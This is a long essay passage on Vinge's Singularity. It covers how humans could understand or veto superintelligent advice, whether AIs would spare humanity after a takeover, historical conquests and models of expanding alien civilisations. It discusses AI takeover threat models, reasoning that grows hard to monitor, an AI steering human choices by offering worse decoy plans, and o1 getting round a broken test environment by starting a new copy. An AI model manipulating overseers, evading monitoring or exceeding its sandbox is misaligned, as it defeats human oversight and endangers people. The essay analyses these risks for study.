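Ten years later, Vinge's view had not changed much further. In 2008 he told Orban, who published the interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), that he was probably more inclined than most people to think nobody could see past the Singularity. He added that this might not matter if humans became smarter on the way there. Moravec had told him in 1982 that the change would look smooth to anyone taking part in it, and that Moravec intended "to ride that curve". This is a good answer for people who alter themselves, but not for everyone else, whose intelligence would fall behind.

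### Four abilities

Understanding a mind can mean predicting what it will achieve, predicting what it will do, following its reasons, or checking its results. These abilities are worth separating, though much of the 1998 debate treated them as one.

Chess shows the difference between the first two. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know what moves Kasparov would make. He could only guess the best move he could see himself, and he would make the same guess for an ordinary grandmaster. He still expected Kasparov to beat the grandmaster. Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of confidence. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the stronger player's expected score is

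*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the difference between the two ratings. A player who is 400 points ahead can expect to score 0.91 per game, and one who is 800 points ahead 0.99. Now suppose a spectator guesses each of the winner's moves correctly 30% of the time. The spectator would get all the moves of a 40-move game right about once in 10^21 games, but would almost never be wrong about who was going to win.

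In Arbital, an online reference work on AI, "Vingean uncertainty" means that as a mind becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

The entry also describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that an observer would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer makes the same predictions about each program's next move, but expects RandomBlue to play a much worse game. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the observer missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

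An observer can predict the outcome because the rules of chess define winning and Deep Blue can act only on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates this limit with a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world would have no such limit. People might not know its goals, but they might still recognise some of its methods. For example, someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

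Knowing a mind's goal lets people predict only the part of the outcome that the mind cares about. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict the turns, but he confidently expects to catch his plane. In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim imagines a machine that is asked to make sure someone does not miss a flight, and does so by hacking South Korea's Incheon airport and shutting it down. Someone who knew the machine's goal could have predicted that the passenger would not miss the flight, but might not have foreseen the shutdown. If what happens to unaltered humans is only a side effect of a superintelligence's plans, knowing what it wants may tell them very little about their own future.

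A person can also have one of the other two abilities without the other. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds, and a person can do it without knowing how anyone found the numbers. Economic advice is much harder to check, because even after a government has followed it, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

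| Ability | Weak player watching a chess champion | Government advised by a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outcome | Usually | Only if it knows the adviser's goals |
| Predicting the actions | Rarely | Rarely |
| Following the reasons | Sometimes, with help | Perhaps in outline |
| Checking the result | Yes, at checkmate | Slowly, and for some decisions never |

### Whether people can understand anything in principle

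The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further than Hanson. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that humans are capable of every kind of thought that AIs will be. In his view, a brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program, limited only by speed and memory, and people can remove both limits by adding hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that humans cannot, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that even if understanding some idea required a special part of the brain, engineers could build a device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain.

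Patel doubted that people could expand their speed and memory so easily. For people who stay unaltered, limits on speed and memory are most of what would keep them from understanding superhuman minds. In 2016, for example, three computer scientists settled a question about colouring whole numbers with a computer proof that filled about 200 terabytes. Each step is simple, but reading the proof at 25 characters a second without stopping would take about 250,000 years, so no unaided person could follow all of it.

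Deutsch could fairly answer that a long list of steps is not an explanation, and that someone may yet find a short reason for the same result. Students now learn in a year mathematics that took centuries to develop. Whether people could keep up with machines this way depends on how much faster the machines think. Suppose a person can learn a discovery in 1% of the time a person would need to make it, and a machine thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person. In one year, the machine would make discoveries that would take a person 1,000 years to make and ten years to learn. On these assumptions, a person could keep up only with a machine that thinks up to 100 times as fast.

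Ten people who divided the work could only just keep up. This supports Hanson's point that groups can understand things that no single member understands. But none of the ten would understand more than a tenth of the work, so they would have to trust one another about how the parts fitted together.

A contributor to *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. He says he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but the child would not have known why he was doing it and could not have worked out a rule he had forgotten. He accepts that if engineers gradually added hardware that worked seamlessly with his brain, a later version of himself could come to understand anything, but says that later self still could not come back and explain it to him now.

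So Deutsch, Moravec and this critic largely agree about people who enhance themselves. The argument from universality is much less help to people who don't, because it shows that they are capable of every essential kind of thought but not that they have enough time to do the thinking.

### What AI systems have shown so far

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best human players could learn anything from it. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that represented chess ideas. They kept only ideas that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

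Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that involved some of these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions that involved the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

Four players are too few to show how much of the gain came from the ideas and how much from practice with that kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues had also chosen ideas that were easy to teach, so the experiment shows that people can learn some superhuman chess knowledge, but not what share of it. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, without any explanation in words. People might have to learn the same way from the mind with very good intuition that Vinge described, and this probably works best for people who are already experts.

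People can trust a mathematical result without understanding its proof if a computer program has checked the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, many of them with machine-checked proofs. A proof checker accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The reader still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it appears to mean.

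Mathematicians had reason to want such checks before AI wrote proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly by computer, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was right. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a version that a computer could check, finishing in 2014. The computer check removed almost all the remaining doubt but did not make the proof easier for a person to follow.

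OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. People who want to rely on those results have to work through the reasoning themselves or get a machine to formalise it. A specialist who needed two weeks for each manuscript would take about 28 years to read all 722. Specialists can share the work, but a model that can write that many manuscripts can presumably write thousands more.

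Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. To prove formally that a plan would leave people free, someone would first have to define freedom in a way that a computer could check, and people have never agreed on a definition. If the definition were bad, a proof checker could still confirm that the plan met it.

Another way to understand AI models is to read their reasoning. Many models write it out before they answer or act, and developers or other programs can check it for harmful plans. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

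People lost the ability to follow Astra's reasons, but not necessarily because its thoughts were too deep for them. A model can do more of its thinking without writing it down, or write text that has little to do with what it then decides. The goldfish argument concerns a difference in depth, yet people could become unable to follow a machine's reasons well before its thinking was that much deeper than theirs. Hidden reasoning is in one way the easier problem, since developers may find training methods that keep the written reasoning informative. Such training would not help a person follow a thought that was too deep for them to understand.

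### Patients, voters and pets

Kim thinks that people who could not follow a superintelligence's discoveries might become "pets receiving conclusions", or might follow its advice without being able to judge it, as the ancient Greeks did with the oracle at Delphi. Kim points out that nobody needs to explain a vet's prescription to a dog. But people already depend on many decisions they do not understand, and they have more control over some of them than others.

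Most patients can't follow a surgeon's reasoning in detail, but they know what they want from the operation, and they can refuse it or ask another surgeon. Licensing boards and courts, advised by other doctors, can punish a bad surgeon. Patients can therefore safely go without medical knowledge partly because other people have it. If only machines understood medicine, a second opinion would still help as long as the second machine was honest and had not inherited the first one's mistakes, though another copy of the same model would be a poor check.

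Voters rarely understand a budget, but they can see whether their lives have improved and can dismiss a government if their lives haven't improved. They could judge a superhuman adviser the same way. This works when results appear before the next election and when someone can repair the damage. It does not protect them from an adviser that does well for twenty years and then recommends one disastrous step that nobody can reverse.

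Dogs often learn to predict a visit to the vet, and some refuse to get into the car, so the owner picks them up and puts them in. The dog's ignorance of medicine is not enough to explain this, because an adult who knows no more medicine can refuse treatment and have that refusal respected. The owner can override the dog because nobody has to respect what it wants. A lack of understanding therefore does not by itself remove self-government. It could do so indirectly if stronger minds decided, as they might with contracts, that unaltered humans understood too little for their choices to count.

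### What a veto is worth

People might keep a formal right to veto whatever a superintelligence proposed, like the "last judge" in Yudkowsky's scheme. An invented example shows how much the value of that veto depends on their judgement. Of every 100 proposals, 99 are good and gain 1 point each, while one is bad and loses either 50 or 200 points. Rejecting a proposal scores zero because it leaves things as they are.

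| How people use the veto | Total if the bad proposal costs 50 | Total if it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 49 | −101 |
| Approve half at random | 24.5 | −50.5 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 |
| Reject 80% of bad proposals and 10% of good ones | 79.1 | 49.1 |

People who can't tell good proposals from bad ones do best to either approve everything or reject everything. A veto is no use to them when approving everything is the better policy. When rejecting everything is better, the veto saves them 101 points, but only if they know how bad the worst proposals are and can do without the good ones. Doing without the good ones may be impossible for a country whose rivals accept everything their machines propose, or for people whose food supply already depends on the machines.

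People with poor judgement might also use the veto badly, because it is natural to reject whatever looks strange. A loyal superintelligence's strangest proposals may be its best, like the surprising moves of Deep Blue, while a disloyal one can make a harmful proposal look ordinary. Rejecting strange proposals could therefore be worse than choosing at random.

A superintelligence that writes the proposals also decides what people can choose from. It could offer the plan it wants alongside two that are clearly worse, and people would freely choose the plan it wants. They would have more power if they could ask for other plans from a machine with no stake in that one.

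People could also accept only proposals they could check, but this would exclude many good ones. If it halved the total value of the good proposals but kept out the bad one, the total would be 49.5. That is slightly better than approving everything if the bad proposal subtracted 50 from the total, and far better if it subtracted 200. Competition would make this rule hard to keep unless everyone had to follow it.

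Simple limits are easier to check than plans. People on a protected Earth would not need to understand posthuman science to notice that machines had started building on their land, so they could govern themselves alongside minds they did not understand, as long as those minds respected the limits. Steering a whole civilisation would be much harder, because they would have to compare its possible futures, including some that nobody could explain to them.

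## Would the strong spare the weak?

Machines that could overrule people might still leave them alone if they gave up almost nothing by doing so. The Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so a machine civilisation could leave it to people and still have nearly everything.

### What Earth's sunlight would cost

Suppose machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, which astronomers call a Dyson sphere. To keep the Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap for its sunlight. The Earth catches light over a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius. By the time sunlight gets that far, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth's share is therefore

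*r*² / 4*d*² = (6.37 × 10^6 m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10^11 m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. The same share of $170 billion is about $77.

Sparing people could require machines to give up more than this. The gap would have to move with the Earth. A fixed gap along the whole orbit would let out about 4.3 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's light, over 90,000 times as much as a moving one. Machines might also want the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the energy in mass limits how much a computer can do. Machines that took the Sun apart could keep people alive only by lighting the Earth artificially.

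The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If a machine economy on Earth ran on fusion and doubled its energy use every year, its waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in just over nine years, which by itself would warm the planet by about 6°C.

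Machines could avoid this by growing more slowly or moving their industry into space first. Christiano, commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay them by something closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects a delay of less than a month. What that costs depends on what the machines want and whether they have rivals:

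| What the machines give up | What they lose |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's output |
| One month, if they care only about how much they can eventually reach | about 1.5 × 10^−11 of the reachable universe |
| One month, if a reward loses 10% of its value for each year they wait | about 0.9% of the value of everything they expect |
| One month, if a rival's industry doubles every month | half their size relative to that rival |

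The reachable universe shrinks because space is expanding. Nothing that leaves today can reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, and each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year. The loss would matter little to a patient machine without rivals, but even a month's delay could matter a great deal to one that is impatient or in a race. Greenblatt lists both impatience and competition as cases in which a machine's slight concern for people might not save them. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

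### Whether a small cost is a reason to pay it

Christiano argues that sparing people would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for keeping them alive would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks the preferences of intelligent minds are usually messy, so an AI could easily care a little about the civilisation that created it. He still puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

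Yudkowsky replies that Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to do it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of things he could choose from. A machine with no concern for people would likewise have no reason to choose the Earth as the place to leave a gap.

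A superintelligence might also have a reason to kill people. Soares argues that humans, having just built one superintelligence, could build another that might become its rival. One commenter answered that a machine civilisation would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human. That would weaken the motive for killing people but leave them under permanent guard.

Yudkowsky also explains why he expects machines to want all the sunlight, even though a few power stations' worth of energy might be enough. Companies train AI to solve difficult problems, which rewards persistence. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 found that the computer it was meant to break into had failed to start. It found another way in, started a new copy and got the answer from it. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is much less than wanting unlimited energy. Yudkowsky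 adds that even a lazy machine might build a hard-working one to serve it.

The two sides mostly agree that a machine with no concern for people and no outside reason to spare them would not do so, but they disagree about how likely such a machine is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book, that slight concern helps only if it is the right kind. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. A machine that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly alter people to suit its other preferences, or grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world.

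This argument gives strong reason to doubt that a machine's slight concern for people would give them a good life, but weaker reason to doubt that they would survive. A machine that simply disliked destroying existing things could spare people without understanding their wishes very well. But Greenblatt notes that a machine with very little concern might let the oceans boil and keep people in a shelter, or keep only uploads, because that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

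Greenblatt puts the chance of at least slight motivation to spare people at 85%, and the chance that this motivation would fail to protect them from industrial growth at about 20%. After adding other dangers, such as violence during the takeover, he estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. One reader put the chance of any such motivation at no more than 10 to 15%. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* predicts either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back. Careful people's estimates differ widely, and nobody has data that could settle the question.

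### Reasons that do not need kindness

I. J. Good proposed what Vinge called a "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find the source. He thought it a wonderful idea, but said most of his friends didn't believe it because its payoff was so hard to state.

The ordinary Golden Rule has an obvious benefit when the people you treat well can return the favour. *Xenology*, a study of extraterrestrial life, discusses a proposal that alien civilisations should follow this rule with one another. But under Good's rule, the weaker side has nothing to offer, so the reward has to come from a third party that is stronger than both and may never have met the people the machine spared.

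Even a small chance of such a reward could justify sparing the Earth. Suppose a machine estimates that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting something stronger, and that sparing the Earth would raise its chance of being spared in that case by one in 100,000. If the stronger mind could take everything the machine has, sparing the Earth is worth one part in 100 million of the machine's wealth, about 22 times what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. But a stronger mind might not care how the machine had behaved, or might prefer machines that wasted nothing on the weak. The machine has no obvious way to tell which is more likely, so the expected reward could just as well be zero or negative.

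In a more definite version, the stronger mind sets a test on purpose. Rolf Nelson suggested this on an online forum in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed it briefly in *Superintelligence*. Matolcsi (2024) worked it out in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He imagines that some civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its goals, and then spreads across much of the universe. It uses a little of its wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. A young AI inside one of these simulations can't tell it from reality.

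If the machine takes over but leaves people free on Earth, and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them, the simulators reward it with ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten itself, it gets at most a server to run on. A machine that takes over the real Earth doesn't know that its world is real. Let *s* be the probability it gives to being in such a test. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is a simulation, so mercy pays if

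10*s* > 1 − *s*,

which means that *s* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward were 1,000 planets, a probability of 0.1% would be enough.

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, history splits into branches, and people in successful branches might give up resources in exchange for mercy in failed ones. According to Matolcsi, Soares doubts that they would have enough to offer. If success needed 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would succeed, and its people could not get back even one star in trade. Matolcsi does not believe that the odds are nearly that bad. He also thinks it makes more sense to count branches from 200 years ago, when far more could still have gone differently. When Soares suggested that people in successful branches might prefer to use their planets for something else, Matolcsi promised to contribute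 from his own share.

Timing may be a bigger problem. The machine has to bind itself while it is clever enough to conquer the world but not clever enough to judge whether its world is real. That period might be very short or might not exist. Even if the plan works, it protects only the Earth. Matolcsi asks the machine to let people live there freely for at least a billion years, with as little interference as possible. They would still govern themselves but would have no influence over the rest of the universe.

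### When stronger peoples met weaker ones

History has many examples of what stronger people did when they could take what they wanted. Most of the early population figures below are rough, and historians' estimates for Mexico and Peru vary several-fold.

| Case | Change in numbers | Agency that remained | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico, from 1519 | perhaps 10 million or more to about 1 million by the early 1600s | Survival, and self-government for some towns | Disease, conquest with local allies, demand for workers |
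| Peru, from 1532 | perhaps 9 million to about 600,000 by 1620 | Survival, and some local self-government | Disease, civil war, demand for workers |
| Tasmania, from 1803 | perhaps 5,000 to about 200 by 1833 | Survival through a few families | Demand for land, violence, disease |
| Moriori, from 1835 | about 1,700 to 101 by 1862 | Survival | Killing, slavery, disease |
| Japan, from 1853 | growth | Survival, self-government and eventually steering | Distance, rivalry between the strong, imitation |
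| Sentinelese, today | unknown, perhaps 50 to 200 | Survival and self-government | Isolation, little to take, law |

The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas were helped by local allies, disease and civil war as well as technology. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico with a few hundred men, but tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside him when he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, just after an Inca civil war. Tlaxcala, a state that had helped Cortés against its Aztec enemies while the Spanish still needed allies, kept its own council and special privileges under the Spanish Crown. The Crown mostly honored its bargain with the Tlaxcalans, although it never treated them as equals.

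Usefulness also explains part of the difference between Peru and Tasmania. The Spanish wanted workers, so they had a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them free. From the 1570s they forced thousands of men a year to work in the silver mines at Potosí. British settlers in Tasmania wanted land for sheep and had little use for Aboriginal labour. The colonial authorities sent most of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend largely from women who lived with sealers on other islands. Yudkowsky similarly argues that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

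Neither government was completely indifferent. In 1542 the Spanish Crown passed laws to protect Indigenous people from slavery and other abuses. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the laws, and the Crown gave up some of the main provisions. Britain had told Tasmania's first lieutenant-governor to make the colonists treat Aboriginal people kindly. These cases count against Christiano's argument, because their rulers' slight concern did little to restrain settlers who stood to gain a lot. A single machine in full control would not have this problem, but a society of competing machines might.

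Peaceful customs and shared ancestry with their attackers did not protect the Moriori, a Polynesian people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two mainland tribes, some of them armed with guns, arrived on a European ship. The Moriori met and decided to keep their ancestral law against killing. The newcomers killed several hundred of them and enslaved the rest. In 1870 a colonial court awarded more than 97% of the land to the Māori claimants. In 2021 New Zealand passed a law to settle the Moriori's claims.

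Japan had several advantages that the Moriori lacked. When American warships forced it to open its ports in 1853 and 1854, it already had a strong administration and many educated people. The Western powers mainly wanted trade, and each had reason to stop the others from taking too much. Japan signed treaties that exempted foreigners from its courts and limited its tariffs. It then copied Western industry, armies and law, ended the foreigners' legal privileges in 1899 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. By then Japan, which had escaped domination by imitating the strong, had defeated China and Russia and annexed Korea, a weaker neighbour.

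The Sentinelese live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal and attack most people who land there. India could easily conquer them, but instead it bans outsiders from coming within about nine kilometres, and it did not punish the Sentinelese when they killed an American missionary in 2018. They govern themselves because the island has little that anyone wants and because a much stronger state protects it by law. The Great Andamanese lived on nearby islands where the British established a penal colony in 1858. Their numbers fell from several thousand to about 20 in around a century.

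### Apes and horses

Human treatment of animals is a closer analogy to strong superhumanity, because humans and animals differ partly in the quality of their minds. The mountain gorilla population of the Virunga mountains grew from about 250 in 1981 to 604 by 2016. People guard the gorillas against poachers, treat their injuries and pay a great deal to see them, but the gorillas do not govern themselves.

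Orangutans are a better test of whether the strong spare the weak when it costs them little. Governments and conservation groups spent about $1 billion on orangutans between 2000 and 2019, a little under a millionth of the world's income over those years. That is hundreds of times the billionth that Christiano and Greenblatt consider enough to save humanity. Yet Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, mostly to hunting and forest clearing. Many people wanted orangutans to live, but the people clearing the forests were not the ones who would pay to preserve the trees. Machines might be much better at acting on their weaker preferences, but only if those that cared about humans could restrain the others.

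The number of working horses in the United States collapsed when machines replaced them. The country now has more than six million horses, about twice its total of horses and mules in 1960. Soares points out that the horses left after the species stopped being economically useful survive because some people like them.

### What carries over to other minds

Counting the cases above would not give a reliable probability. People can pick Tasmania to support alarm or Japan to support reassurance. Egypt also built modern factories and a modern army in the early nineteenth century, but Britain occupied it in 1882. Historians write more about disasters than about uneventful contacts, which makes the record look worse than what happened, but the record also leaves out peoples who disappeared without a trace. Comparing neighbours, such as the Sentinelese and the Great Andamanese, helps a little because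 more of their circumstances were alike.

Some causes carry over better than others. Machines would not give people smallpox, but their waste heat or pollution could also harm people unintentionally. Rivalry between the strong helped Japan, and rivalry between similarly powerful machines could help people for a time, but it could also speed up the industrial race that Christiano fears. Imitation worked for Japan because Japanese engineers could learn anything Western engineers knew. Unaltered humans could not copy a mind of a different quality, so Japan is a more hopeful example for people who are willing to change themselves.

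The human cases also depend on human motives. Conquerors wanted land, gold and status, and some enjoyed cruelty. A machine might have none of these motives. But conquerors could also feel pity, marry into the conquered people or convert to their religion, and their descendants could feel ashamed of what their ancestors had done. The Moriori settlement depended on people who thought an old injustice still mattered. A machine without such feelings might never make amends.

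The historical record would apply much more directly to machines that obeyed a company or government, because the stronger side would still have human motives. It is weaker evidence about machines with goals of their own. The weaker peoples and animals in these cases, like Vinge's rabbits, had no say in what the stronger side wanted, but humans will have at least some influence over the minds they build.

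## Less advanced civilisations in a galaxy with post-singularity ones

Civilisations on different planets would rarely be as close in age as Europeans and the peoples they conquered. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a wave of settlement moving at half the speed of light could cross it in about 200,000 years. If a hundred civilisations arose at random times over five billion years, the first would on average be about 50 million years ahead of the second, roughly 250 times as long as the crossing would take. The first civilisation could therefore occupy every star in the galaxy before the second existed.

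Settlers who stopped to build would take longer. If each hop covered ten light years and each colony spent 500 years preparing the next launch, the crossing would take about five million years. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) notes that most published estimates are around ten million years. Even that is short compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

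An older civilisation would therefore usually decide a younger one's fate before it existed. Humans have been around for about 300,000 of the Earth's 4.5 billion years, so a wave of settlers arriving at a random moment would have had about one chance in 15,000 of finding humans. Most likely they would have found only microbes. To spare humanity, they would have had to leave those microbes alone for billions of years in case intelligent life evolved from them.

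If one star in a million has a living planet, settlers could leave all such stars alone and give up only a millionth of the galaxy's stars. But to do this, they would have to care about beings who did not yet exist and probably never would.

### How far one civilisation could spread

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation, expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If he was right, any past Singularity in our galaxy should have sent such a wave through our solar system, but nobody has found a trace of one. This is a sharp form of the Fermi paradox, which is that alien civilisations seem to have had the opportunity to spread, yet we see no sign of them.

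Colonisation need not stop at the edge of a galaxy. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilisation able to travel between stars would find it relatively easy to launch ships to every galaxy within reach. The six hours in the title are the time the Sun would take to supply the energy for the launches.

A rough calculation shows why spreading between galaxies is plausible. A 500-tonne ship moving at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 7 × 10^21 joules, and the Sun gives off about 8 × 10^30 joules in six hours. With no losses, that energy would launch 1.2 billion ships, about ten for each galaxy they could reach at that speed. A civilisation would first need to collect nearly all the Sun's light and build machines that could copy themselves from raw material at their destination, and nobody has done either.

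If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, people have to explain the silence of far more than one galaxy. According to a SciTechDaily statement about the paper, restraint could explain this only if it were so strong that no civilisation in billions of galaxies ever chose to expand.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculated how few launches it would take. His model has three inputs: how often a galaxy launches a self-spreading wave, how fast the wave moves and when the first launches become possible. He found how many galaxies would have to launch a wave for half the universe to be full by now:

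| Speed of the wave | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Galaxies per launch |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million |
| Nearly light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion |

A half-full universe is also sensitive to changes in the launch rate. In Kipping's model, the filled share of the universe is 1 − 2^(−*m*), where *m* is the launch rate as a multiple of the rate that fills half of it. Doubling that rate fills 75% of the universe, and multiplying it by ten fills 99.9%.

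Kipping counts a region as full only if observers like us can no longer arise in it, so his result concerns ruthless expansion. Civilisations that spread but left young worlds alone could be much more common without contradicting it.

Real waves of settlement might also leave gaps. Kipping cites 1998 work by Geoffrey Landis that treated settlement like water seeping through porous rock. Some colonies send out new ones and others stop, so large regions can stay empty by chance, and a young civilisation in one of them would owe its freedom to that chance. Kipping thinks gaps are more likely if the settlers are biological and looking for pleasant worlds than if they are self-copying machines, which can probably use almost any rock.

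### The loud-aliens model

Robin Hanson came to the subject by asking why humans have appeared so early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some of them by a factor of about two thousand, so most of the time in which life could evolve seems to lie in the future. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that what it calls hard steps make our early appearance even more puzzling.

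A hard step is a stage in evolution that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligent life needs *n* such steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to complete them. On these assumptions, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

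Hanson and colleagues suggest that some civilisations become "loud", or "grabby", which means that they expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control. Once they have filled the universe, there is no empty region left where a civilisation like ours could arise. On this view, humans seem early only when compared with later civilisations that will never exist.

The model needs three numbers:

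1. **The number of hard steps.** If *e* hard steps happened on Earth within a window of 5.4 billion years, the gaps between them, including those at either end, should average 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. The Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which gives about 4 steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives about 12. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for the power in their model, after allowing for several corrections.
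2. **How often loud civilisations appear.** Humans might become loud within the next ten million years or so. Hanson and colleagues therefore treat today's date as a random sample from the dates on which loud civilisations begin. They argue that this works even if humans never expand.
3. **How fast they expand.** People see no changed regions in the sky, which suggests an expansion speed of more than half that of light.

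Arrival times explain the last estimate, which seems odd at first. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from a civilisation that began a billion light years away takes a billion years to get here. If the civilisation spreads at half the speed of light, its settlers arrive a billion years after the light, which gives anyone living here that much warning. At 90% of the speed of light, the warning is only 111 million years. Seeing no such civilisations is therefore much less surprising if they spread fast.

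By these estimates, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet a loud civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years. Any civilisation that stays at home can therefore expect to be left alone for only a limited time.

Two loud civilisations that met at a border would each have had time to develop as far as they could. This partly supports Good's rule about treating inferiors well, because an expanding civilisation could expect to meet powerful neighbours who might care how it had behaved. But the rule depends on meeting someone stronger, and these neighbours might only be equals.

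The model also gives little hope of finding quiet aliens. Unless there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every loud one, we should not expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. If one quiet civilisation in a hundred became loud, the expected number of others in the galaxy's history would be less than 0.01. We could expect one to be active now only if the ratio were above ten million to one, even if quiet civilisations typically lasted a million years.

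Hanson and colleagues leave open whether loud civilisations destroy younger ones. They allow that some might let younger civilisations arise inside their territory, but they assume that the younger ones could clearly see that they were inside it. Their model therefore does not cover a civilisation that hides from the people it protects.

### What the critics dispute

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. It proposes that complex life could not evolve until the Earth had changed, and then evolved fairly predictably. On this view, humans appeared late in the Earth's habitable period because the conditions they need appeared late.

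They do not claim to have disproved hard steps. If they are right, though, Hanson loses his reason for thinking that long-lived planets have an overwhelming advantage. Intelligent life might also be common, which would make the silence harder to explain.

Another criticism is that the model assumes every planet needs the same number of hard steps. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that step difficulties vary so widely that, if there are several routes to intelligence, one number of steps is probably far more likely than the others. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that the model is also hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that our part of the universe is typical. A mostly full universe can look empty to us only if we live in one of the parts that nobody has reached.

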